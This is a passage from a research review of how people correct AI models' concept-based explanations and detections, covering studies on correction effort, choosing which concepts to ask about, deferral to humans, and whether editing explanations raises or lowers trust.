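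The model accuracy above which human review stops helping depends heavily on the difficulty of the image. The researchers had tested the photographs on other people and chosen the ones that produced the most and the least accurate answers. Overall, people scored 88% on the easy photographs and 62% on the difficult ones. The published averages imply that review would help only if the model was right less than about 90% of the time on the easy photographs, or less than about 56% of the time on the difficult ones.

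People could probably do better with more time and sharper images. The researchers blurred the images heavily so that some of the answers would be uncertain. But the results show that a correction tool can lower the quality of a model's explanations even when its users are trying to help.

The experiments mainly tested whether people's judgement depends on when they see the model's errors (order effects). In the first experiment, one group saw a model that was right on 40% of the first 20 boxes and 80% of the last 20. A second group saw the reverse, and a third saw 60% throughout. On difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong, the first group's final boxes overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. People who saw most of the errors early thus seem to have relied on the model slightly less.

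In the second experiment, people completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. The model's accuracy in the first session changed their scores in the second by no more than about two points, so the order of the errors mattered far less than the difficulty of the photographs.

### When a correction takes more work

People may notice an error and still leave it because fixing it takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people, who checked numbers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse-gas emissions. Everyone could accept a number or flag it as wrong, but half also had to type the right number whenever they flagged one.

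The researchers scored the last seven of the ten tables each person saw. The AI's number was right in three of them and wrong in four. People who had to type a replacement flagged fewer numbers than people who only had to flag, so they accepted more wrong numbers but rejected fewer right ones. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the flag-only group. This difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for people's backgrounds, attitudes and time on the task.

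The extra work of typing discouraged both good corrections and mistaken ones. The two effects roughly balanced in a test where most of the numbers were wrong. By the break-even rule, the typing requirement would probably improve overall accuracy if the AI were usually right, but users would still leave more of its errors uncorrected.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another fix them, so that the work of fixing errors doesn't discourage anyone from flagging them. With an editable explanation, the same person normally does both, but an interface could still let users mark a concept as doubtful without requiring them to choose a new value.

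The type of error made much more difference than the typing requirement:

| What was wrong with the number | People who flagged it |
|---|---|
| A mistyped or invented value | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A value that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

People could find the first two errors by comparing the number with the table, but they had to apply the rules to find the third. In another table, the AI's number was right, but only 21% of people judged it correctly. To see why it was right, they needed to know about two ways of reporting emissions from electricity. How well people correct explanations probably also depends on the knowledge required. For example, most people can see whether a bird's throat is rusty, but fewer can judge whether its bill counts as cone-shaped.

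A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI. The more sceptical people caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct numbers. The test favoured sceptics, because someone who rejected every number would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted every number.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of people made no clear difference. It also did not matter whether the AI's first three numbers were all right or all wrong, which fits the small order effects that Pesenti and colleagues found. The researchers scored only whether people flagged the right numbers, so their accuracy figures do not measure how often the typed replacements were correct.

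### Missed objects and false ones

The effort needed to correct a model also depends on the kind of mistake it makes. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) watched professional annotators mark faces in videos so that software could blur them. Annotators could delete a false detection with two mouse clicks, even if its box ran through many frames. To add a missed face, they had to draw a box and adjust it as the face moved. Boxes that followed a face badly took the longest to fix, because annotators had to adjust them frame by frame or start again.

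The researchers therefore expected annotators to work faster with a model that drew too many boxes than with one that drew too few. They divided 78 professionals into three groups, and each group marked the same 24 videos. One group worked without AI, one with a "restrained" model that drew only high-confidence boxes, and one with a "zealous" model that also drew low-confidence ones. The F1 scores in the table penalise both false boxes and missed faces.

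| Help | Model's own F1 score | F1 score after people's work | Time per 30-second video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No model | 94.5% | 1.05 hours |
| Restrained model | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 hours |
| Zealous model | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 hours |

The zealous model's suggestions were worse by this measure, but the group that used it reached almost the same final score in 20% less time and missed significantly fewer faces. A model's accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much work correcting it takes.

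The study does not isolate the effect of missed faces, because the two models differed in other ways. Xu and colleagues designed the zealous model for human reviewers, and it removed very brief boxes that annotators found tedious to fix. The restrained model used a standard tracking method intended for fully automatic systems.

By these scores, both teams achieved complementarity. However, the researchers built the "true" boxes from the participants' own submissions, which an expert then reviewed.

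The groups then marked 12 more videos without AI. People who had worked with the restrained model were now slower than both other groups, and they missed more faces than the people who had worked with the zealous one. The researchers suggest that these people had become used to the restrained model's incomplete boxes and come to see that standard as good enough.

The same reasoning could apply to other explanations. If users can delete a doubtful feature with one click but have to describe a missing one in words, a system should probably show more doubtful features. In the email and sparrow experiments, users could correct either kind of mistake with one click, so showing more concepts as present would help only if people notice false concepts more easily than missing ones.

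### Choosing what to ask

A system can save users from searching a long list by asking them about particular concepts. The best one to ask about is usually a concept that the model is unsure of and that would change the label. Shin and colleagues combine these two considerations in one score. If p is the model's probability that a concept is present, then

expected change = p × D(present) + (1 − p) × D(absent)

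D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the label probabilities would change after each answer. To calculate it, the system multiplies each label's new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, then adds up the results.

Suppose a model gives Eastern Bluebird and Indigo Bunting a probability of 50% each, and gives both "rusty throat" and "wing bars" a 50% chance of being present. If a rusty throat would raise the bluebird to 90% and its absence would lower it to 10%, then D is the same for both answers:

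0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37

If the answer about wing bars would move the bluebird's probability only to 55% or 45%, the same calculation gives 0.005. The system should therefore ask about the throat. A rule based only on uncertainty could not choose between the two concepts, because the model is equally unsure about both.

Simple uncertainty still worked well on CUB-200. Shin and colleagues halved the error with 12 corrections when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first, compared with 43 in random order. On skin images, choosing concepts by expected change worked best, but its advantage over random order was smaller. They also found that a fixed number of corrections helped more when the system could direct them to the images that needed them most, instead of dividing them equally.

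Some questions also cost more to answer than others. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, include this cost in their score:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

They set the weights α, β and γ using held-out data. For chest X-rays, they consulted specialists and gave each concept a difficulty score of 1, 3 or 10. A non-expert can easily see whether a patient has a support device, for instance, but only a radiologist can judge some other concepts. After five questions, their method was 5 to 10% more accurate than competing ones on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays, according to the paper's abstract.

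Their measure of influence compares the current probability of the predicted label with its average probability over the possible answers, so opposite changes can cancel out. In the bluebird example, the average of 90% and 10% is 50%, the same as the current probability. The throat would have no influence by this measure, although the answer about it would practically settle the label. Expected change avoids this by measuring the size of each change before averaging.

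A bigger problem is that both teams tested their rules with oracle answers. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, the system asked about the colour under a bird's tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of its wings, which were closed. The model was unsure because the photograph did not show these features clearly. The oracle could answer from the species' recorded values, but a person looking at the photograph might have to guess. A rule based on the model's uncertainty can therefore select the questions that people are least able to answer.

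### When people are unsure

One solution is to let people say how sure they are. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to describe two bird photographs each, using 28 groups of concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. For each group, people selected the options they thought possible and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. This produced 4,984 descriptions. Several models had misclassified about half of the photographs, so the set was harder than usual.

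The researchers checked whether people's stated probabilities were well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the features given an 80% chance were actually present. Most people did reasonably well, but partly because they gave a probability of zero to many rare features that were easy to rule out, such as purple feathers. In general, people rated unlikely features too low and likely ones too high, and they often chose exactly 0% or 100%.

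Some of these apparent errors may not be people's fault, because the researchers judged the answers against average labels for each species, which do not fit unusual birds such as the white-bellied tern. But they also checked some answers by hand and found real mistakes.

Concept models did not handle the uncertain answers well. Some answers corrected a wrong label, but others turned a right label into a wrong one. In simulations with chest X-rays and handwritten digits, even a little uncertainty made corrections much less useful to models trained only on concept values of 0 or 1. Training on uncertain values helped, but too much uncertainty in the training data made the models worse.

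Simpler answers can be ambiguous. The people who originally labelled CUB-200 could say only that they were "guessing", "probably" right or "definitely" right. Collins and colleagues found that accuracy could change dramatically depending on the number they substituted for "probably". It is also unclear from the word which options the person had in mind. Someone may be unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed but certain that it is not rounded. If the system spreads the doubt over every beak shape, it loses the information that the beak is not rounded.

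An interface that collects probabilities avoids this ambiguity but takes longer to use. A quicker option might be a "can't tell" button that leaves the model's estimate unchanged.

### Learning when not to ask

People can also be confident when they are wrong. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learns when a person is likely to do better than it. For each concept and for the final label, the model either gives its own answer or defers to the person. It trains on examples of both the person's answers and the correct ones.

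The rule that training tries to approximate gives each wrong answer a penalty of 1, whoever made it, and adds a charge, λ, for every question that the model hands over. The model should therefore ask only if

chance that the person is wrong + λ < chance that the model is wrong

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a throat, and the person is wrong 20% of the time. With λ = 0.05, the person's error rate plus λ is 0.25, which is below the model's 0.30, so the person should be consulted. With λ = 0.15, the sum is 0.35, so the model's answer should be used. If the person were wrong 40% of the time, the model's answer should be used even with λ = 0.

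Across the CUB-200 dataset, a model that could request a person's answers about concepts named species no more accurately than a version that could not. The researchers simulated the person and made some of the answers wrong, based on how sure the original labellers had been. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%. In one example, however, the model selected five of the 112 concepts to check for a sparrow partly hidden by grass, and the answers corrected its species label.

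The model could also leave the choice of species to the simulated person, who was always right. When λ was 0.05 or less, the model did this for nearly every photograph, so its accuracy of almost 100% came from the simulated person's answers. As λ rose from 0.10 to 0.50, the share of photographs that the model labelled by itself rose from 74.6% to 88.9%.

A test with everyday objects is more informative about labels because real people supplied them, although any concept values supplied were still oracle values. People could see differences that the concept list left out, which helped because the concepts could not fully separate some categories, such as cats and deer. When asking people carried no penalty, the model labelled 81.6% of the images itself and passed the rest to them, and the combined accuracy was 98.4%. A penalty of λ = 0.5 left little incentive to ask people, and accuracy fell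 to 82.9%.

The method needs enough of a person's past answers to learn from, which a system would not have for a new user. Its only protection against mistaken corrections is to avoid asking for them. Pugnana and colleagues' model accepts any answer it receives and has no rule for a user who edits a concept without being asked. A system could compare the user's usual accuracy with its own before accepting such an edit, but that could underrate a user who made the edit because the feature was unusually clear in that photograph.

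## Does editing an explanation lead people to trust the model too much?

No published study appears to have shown that editing an explanation makes people accept more of a model's mistakes. Over-trust (accepting a model's output more often than its accuracy warrants) is still a reasonable worry, because a user who edits an explanation until the model agrees with them has partly produced that agreement. Experimental results are mixed. Blackjack players agreed with a model more often after changing its concepts, but people who corrected a face detector's boxes said they trusted it less.

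### Why agreement after an edit is weak evidence

Suppose a birder is 60% sure that a photograph shows an Eastern Bluebird, and the only other possibility is an Indigo Bunting. A model that is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the birder's, also labels it a bluebird. The chance that both are right is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The birder should therefore now be

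0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 86% sure

Now suppose the birder can edit the model's concepts and tends to keep going until the label looks right. The model ends up agreeing in 90% of the cases where the birder is right and 70% of the cases where the birder is wrong. Agreement then justifies a confidence of only

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 66%

A birder who treated this agreement as an independent second opinion would be 20 percentage points too confident. The 90% and 70% are invented, but in general, agreement is evidence only if it happens more often when the user is right than when the user is wrong, so it would not be evidence if editing could always produce it.

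The 66% is also an average over two very different situations. Assume that edits never undo an agreement that was there from the start. When the birder is right, the model agrees at once in 80% of cases, and edits bring agreement in another 10%. When the birder is wrong, the model agrees at once in 20% of cases, and edits bring agreement in another 50%. If the model agreed only after editing, the birder's chance of being right is

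(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 23%

This is slightly lower than the 27% the birder should have settled on when the model first disagreed. With these numbers, editing the model until it agrees gives the birder no reason to feel more confident.

Honest corrections can be more informative than this. If the birder notices a rusty throat that the model missed and marks it as present, the new label draws on what the model has learned about which species have rusty throats. But a match between the model's label and the birder's isn't evidence that the throat is rusty, because the birder supplied that value. If the birder mistook a shadow for colour, both labels rest on that mistake.

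### Reported trust, agreement and reliance

Studies conflict partly because they measure trust differently. Some ask people to rate statements such as "The system performs reliably", while others count how often people's decisions match the model's label. Measuring over-trust directly requires counting how often people accept wrong predictions. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) defines over-trust this way, and uses "undertrust" for rejecting correct predictions.

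Agreement is a poor measure of reliance because two people who are good at identifying birds will often agree without either relying on the other. An agreement rate that equals the model's accuracy doesn't show good judgement either. If a model is right on seven images out of ten, someone who agrees with it on seven could have accepted all three wrong labels and rejected three right ones, which would leave them right on only four images.

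People can agree with a model more often and still make better decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 69.9% of correct advice without explanations and 74.6% with static explanations. They overruled 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. The explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong, but at these rates people would still make more correct decisions with them if the AI was right more than about a third of the time.

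### Agreement before and after corrections

Furby and colleagues measured trust as agreement and concluded that correcting concepts can lead to over-trust. The table separates decisions where people changed at least one concept from those where they changed none.

| Label compared with the person's decision | Blackjack, changed | Blackjack, unchanged | Clinicians, changed | Clinicians, unchanged |
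|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | 76.7% | 77.1% | 65.6% | 81.8% |
| Label after the last change | 83.3% | Not applicable | 65.6% | Not applicable |
| Original or edited label | 86.7% | 77.1% | 78.1% | 81.8% |

In blackjack, Furby and colleagues found a significant difference between agreement rates of 86.7% and 77.1% (p = 0.041, one-tailed). But for the 86.7% figure, a move counted as agreement if it matched either the model's original suggestion or one it gave after an edit. Players who tried several edits saw several suggestions, so they had more chances to match one by luck.

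Using only the last suggestion raises the figure from 76.7% to 83.3%. The published averages imply that players changed concepts on about 60 moves, so this rise is about four moves. The difference between 83.3% and 77.1% would not be significant by the same kind of test (p ≈ 0.13).

The claim of over-trust rests mainly on results with the accurate model, because players agreed with it more after changing concepts but did not choose better moves. The published figures imply that players changed concepts on 20 moves with this model. They agreed with its original suggestion on 17 of those moves and with its final suggestion on 18. Overall, they followed only about 80% of its suggestions, although 98.9% were right according to the strategy guide. Players may still have trusted the model too much if they followed suggestions that their own changes had made worse, but a difference of one move is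 too small to show this.

The clinicians, by contrast, agreed with the model's original label less often on images where they made corrections (65.6%) than on the others (81.8%; p = 0.03, one-tailed). Furby and colleagues argue that making corrections helped clinicians match their trust to the model's 70% accuracy, and that they trusted it too much when they made none.

The clinicians may have made corrections where they already disagreed with the model. A dermatologist who sees a melanoma that the model has labelled harmless has a reason to check the concepts. Furby and colleagues recorded only one diagnosis per image, after any corrections, so they can't tell whether the correction or the disagreement came first. The 70% figure is also the wrong comparison, because it is the model's accuracy on all ten images, not just the ones the clinicians corrected.

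The published p-value is also too low. It matches a calculation that treats all 120 diagnoses as independent, but they came from 12 people, two of whom made most of the corrections.

The clinicians agreed with the model's last label exactly as often as with its first, so the corrections did not increase agreement. If each image had two possible labels, the overall figures imply that the clinicians accepted roughly 90% of the right labels and half of the wrong ones. Without diagnoses that the clinicians made alone, we cannot know whether the model caused those mistakes or the images were just difficult.

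### Does control make people readier to use a model?

People may become more willing to use a model because they can change it, even if their changes don't improve it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* summarises experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), who found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify it, even slightly. Their earlier work had found that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when continuing to use them would give better results.

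A small amount of control can therefore help people who trust a good algorithm too little. The same control does harm if the algorithm is worse than the person's own judgement, or if the person's changes make the algorithm worse. People who check one prediction at a time also need to spot individual mistakes, and their willingness to use an algorithm doesn't show whether they can.

The same paper describes an academic citation recommender that comes closer to the problem of self-made agreement. People rated the same recommendations as more relevant when they could adjust its settings, and they tended to accept recommendations right after making an adjustment. This may be sensible with recommendations, however, because people know what they are looking for.

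Liu and colleagues found a gap between how useful people thought a model was and how much it helped them. They tested 1,296 people on each of three tasks. In two tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of pretrial release, and in the third, they identified someone's profession from a short biography. Some people saw static explanations, while others could change a defendant's details, such as age, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

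The interactive versions did not make people more accurate, but people who had them were more likely to find the model's help useful in both of the tasks about defendants. They also took longer, with a median of 12 minutes compared with 7 for the other groups. People in this experiment edited the input instead of the explanation, so it offers only indirect evidence about concept corrections.

An exploratory analysis of the tasks about defendants suggests that letting people choose what to test can strengthen their existing beliefs. People with interactive explanations were more likely to focus on age and race, and less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. Because the tasks had only two possible answers, each of these mistakes meant rejecting a correct prediction, so this result suggests too little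 trust rather than too much.

### Right labels with wrong explanations

Checking only whether people accept wrong labels could miss another harm. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), a study of 160 people, found that when the AI gave correct advice with an incorrect explanation, people picked up flawed reasoning from the explanation, with consequences that lasted after the collaboration ended. The researchers call this a misinformation effect. Incorrect explanations also lowered team performance during the collaboration.

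Editing could also pair a right label with a wrong reason. Suppose a model correctly labels a bird an Indigo Bunting, and the user wrongly marks its throat as rusty. If that concept has little weight in the model, the label stays the same. The user now sees the right species next to a false feature, and may take the unchanged label as confirmation that Indigo Buntings have rusty throats.

When an edit leaves the label unchanged, a wrong prediction can also look more convincing. In the 2024 study of image squares, people judged wrong labels least accurately when their edit didn't change the label. But a user who knows that buntings don't have rusty throats could remove that false feature from an explanation before anyone learned from it. Nobody appears to have tested whether editing spreads more false explanations than it removes.

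People don't always find a false explanation persuasive. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some people saw explanations designed to sound plausible without reflecting how the AI had made its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw no explanation, and participants generally favoured their own intuitions. Song contests may be a special case, since many people already have firm ideas about what makes a winning song.

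### Correcting a model can lower trust

The clearest evidence that making corrections reduces trust comes from *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). In the study, 153 people reviewed 90 photographs on which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. About half could delete false boxes and draw missing ones, while the others only said whether the system was right.

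The simulated system got 80% of the images right overall. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. The researchers told the people who corrected boxes that the system would learn from their corrections, and added a 45-second pause after each round to make this believable.

People who corrected boxes reported less trust (η² = 0.049) and gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy (η² = 0.035). These effects are fairly small, since η² is the share of the variation in people's answers that an effect accounts for, and they did not depend on whether the system improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them.

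The two groups did different work, and only the people who corrected boxes believed that the system was learning. Honeycutt and colleagues separated these two factors in the first of three new experiments, published in 2026. The other two experiments used the classifier of textbook extracts described earlier, and some people edited its list of the five most important words. The system was right 80% of the time in all three.

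| Experiment | People | What some of them edited | Effect on reported trust | Effect on estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Boxes around faces | Lower (p < 0.01) | Lower (p < 0.01) |
| 2026, faces | 107 | Boxes around faces | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.050) |
| 2026, text in a fixed order | 144 | Topic keywords | Not significant (p = 0.431) | Not significant (p = 0.389) |
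| 2026, text in varied orders | 94 | Topic keywords | Not significant (p = 0.226) | Not significant (p = 0.422) |

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, correcting boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither effect was significant in the new analysis of the face task. The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse (η² = 0.037). Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to any measure.

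This does not refute the 2020 result, because a study of 107 people would miss an effect on trust as large as the original more than a third of the time. The study is also not an independent check, because the researchers reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups. Correcting boxes may lower trust somewhat, but the effect is probably small and remains uncertain.

### Matters of fact and matters of opinion

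Honeycutt and colleagues propose that corrections lower trust when they concern facts, such as whether a box contains a face. Choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so people who edit keywords may feel that they are teaching the system how they think rather than correcting its mistakes.

Their experiments don't test this directly. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within a single task, and that the keywords were explanations while the boxes were part of the system's answer. Finding a significant result in one task but not in another also doesn't prove that the tasks differ. The 2026 face experiment, like the text experiments, found no significant effect on trust.

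The text task also involved factual errors, since each extract had one right label and people who gave feedback corrected wrong labels. If correcting factual errors is enough to reduce trust, these people should have trusted the system less than those who gave no feedback, but their trust was not significantly lower.

Where people spend their effort may matter more. In the face task, people had to do extra work only when the system was wrong. In the text task, they could revise the keywords for any extract, including those the system had labeled correctly, so a smaller share of their effort went to its mistakes. This explanation fits the researchers' suggestion about memory and doesn't depend on a difference between fact and opinion.

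Errors may affect trust only if they interfere with the task. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) asked people to count sea creatures in photographs with the help of bounding boxes, with about 36 people in each version of the experiment. Moving every box well away from its correct position did not significantly affect trust or counting accuracy, but removing half the boxes, or adding as many false boxes as true ones, affected both.

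A misplaced box is as much a factual error as a missing one, but people can still use it to count. The errors in the face experiments were missing and false boxes, the kinds that de Witte and colleagues found could lower trust even when people could not correct them. An editing tool might therefore affect trust less if most corrections were small adjustments to boxes.

### Trust among people who edited concepts

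Bogani and colleagues' study provides another test of the idea about facts and opinions, because its sparrow concepts were more factual than its email concepts. Everyone who had used the model rated it on eight statements about trust. Average trust did not differ significantly among people given labels alone, static concepts or editable concepts, for either emails (p = 0.187) or sparrows (p = 0.076).

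When the researchers left out people who could have edited but never did, ratings differed on one statement, "The system can perform the task better than a novice human user". For emails, the median rating was 3.5 among people who edited and 4 among those who saw only a label (p = 0.007). For sparrows, the medians were 4 and 5 (p = 0.005). The drop was slightly larger for sparrows, where the concepts were more factual, but it occurred in both tasks, so it gives the proposed explanation little support.

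The result may also reflect who chose to edit, since people with doubts about the model had more reason to change its concepts, and the researchers asked about trust only at the end. The model was slightly more accurate than unaided people in both tasks, so the statement was true and the lower ratings are not a sign of better judgement about the model.

People can report less trust in a model without relying on it less. In the sparrow experiment, people who edited accepted 91% of the model's right labels and rejected 65% of its wrong ones, compared with 89% and 60% for everyone who had editable concepts. These figures show no sign of over-trust, though they again come from people who chose to edit.

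Editing might instead make people too sure of themselves. In the sparrow experiment, people with editable concepts were more confident in their own answers than people with no support (medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, p = 0.025). Some of this confidence was justified, because they were also more accurate. No other pair of groups differed significantly, and the email experiment found no differences in confidence. But a user who takes the model's agreement as proof that they are right could become overconfident without rating the model more highly, and a trust questionnaire would not detect this.

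### Can practice at finding errors help?

One possible remedy is to let people practise finding a model's mistakes before they rely on it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI gave its verdict and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. Everyone judged ten reviews, then eight, then another ten. The AI was right about eight reviews in each set of ten.

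For the middle eight reviews, three of the four groups did a debugging exercise. They adjusted misleading highlights, decided whether the AI's advice was right, and then saw which adjustments they had missed and whether the advice was correct. Half of the advice in the exercise was wrong. One group saw the AI's best examples first, another saw its worst first, and the third saw the examples in random order. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without the exercise or any feedback.

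The researchers recorded people's answers both before and after they saw the AI's advice, which let them measure reliance more directly than agreement does:

| Measure | All debugging groups, before and after | Worst examples first, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were right | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% → 30% | 43% → 29% |
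| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% → 61% | 59% → 61% |

The debugging exercise did not improve people's use of the AI. They became less willing to accept good advice and hardly any better at resisting bad advice. He et al. suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early gave people a poor first impression. But the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the one that did no debugging, so some of the decline may have come from tiredness. The study took 51 minutes on average instead of the expected 30.

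The exercise may also have addressed the wrong problem, because people already trusted the AI too little. On average, people across all four groups thought it had been right on 5.8 of the first ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. An exercise in which half the AI's advice was wrong was unlikely to raise their trust. The result might be different for people who start out accepting nearly all of its advice. Adjusting the highlights also didn't change the AI's predictions, so the study tested training rather than editable explanations as such.

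There is less evidence for other remedies. In Furby and colleagues' study, adding saliency maps to editable concepts did not significantly change how often clinicians agreed with the model (p = 0.59). Honeycutt and colleagues suggest warning users that correcting errors can distort their view of a system, but they did not test such a warning.

A simpler safeguard would be to keep the model's original label on the screen after an edit. In the bluebird example, the birder should be 86% sure if the model agreed from the start, but 23% sure if it agreed only after an edit. Someone who sees only the final label can easily confuse the two cases. Designers could also ask users for their own answer before showing the model's, as He and colleagues did, and again after any edits. Comparing the answers would show whether editing had changed the user's mind, and whether the change was for the better.
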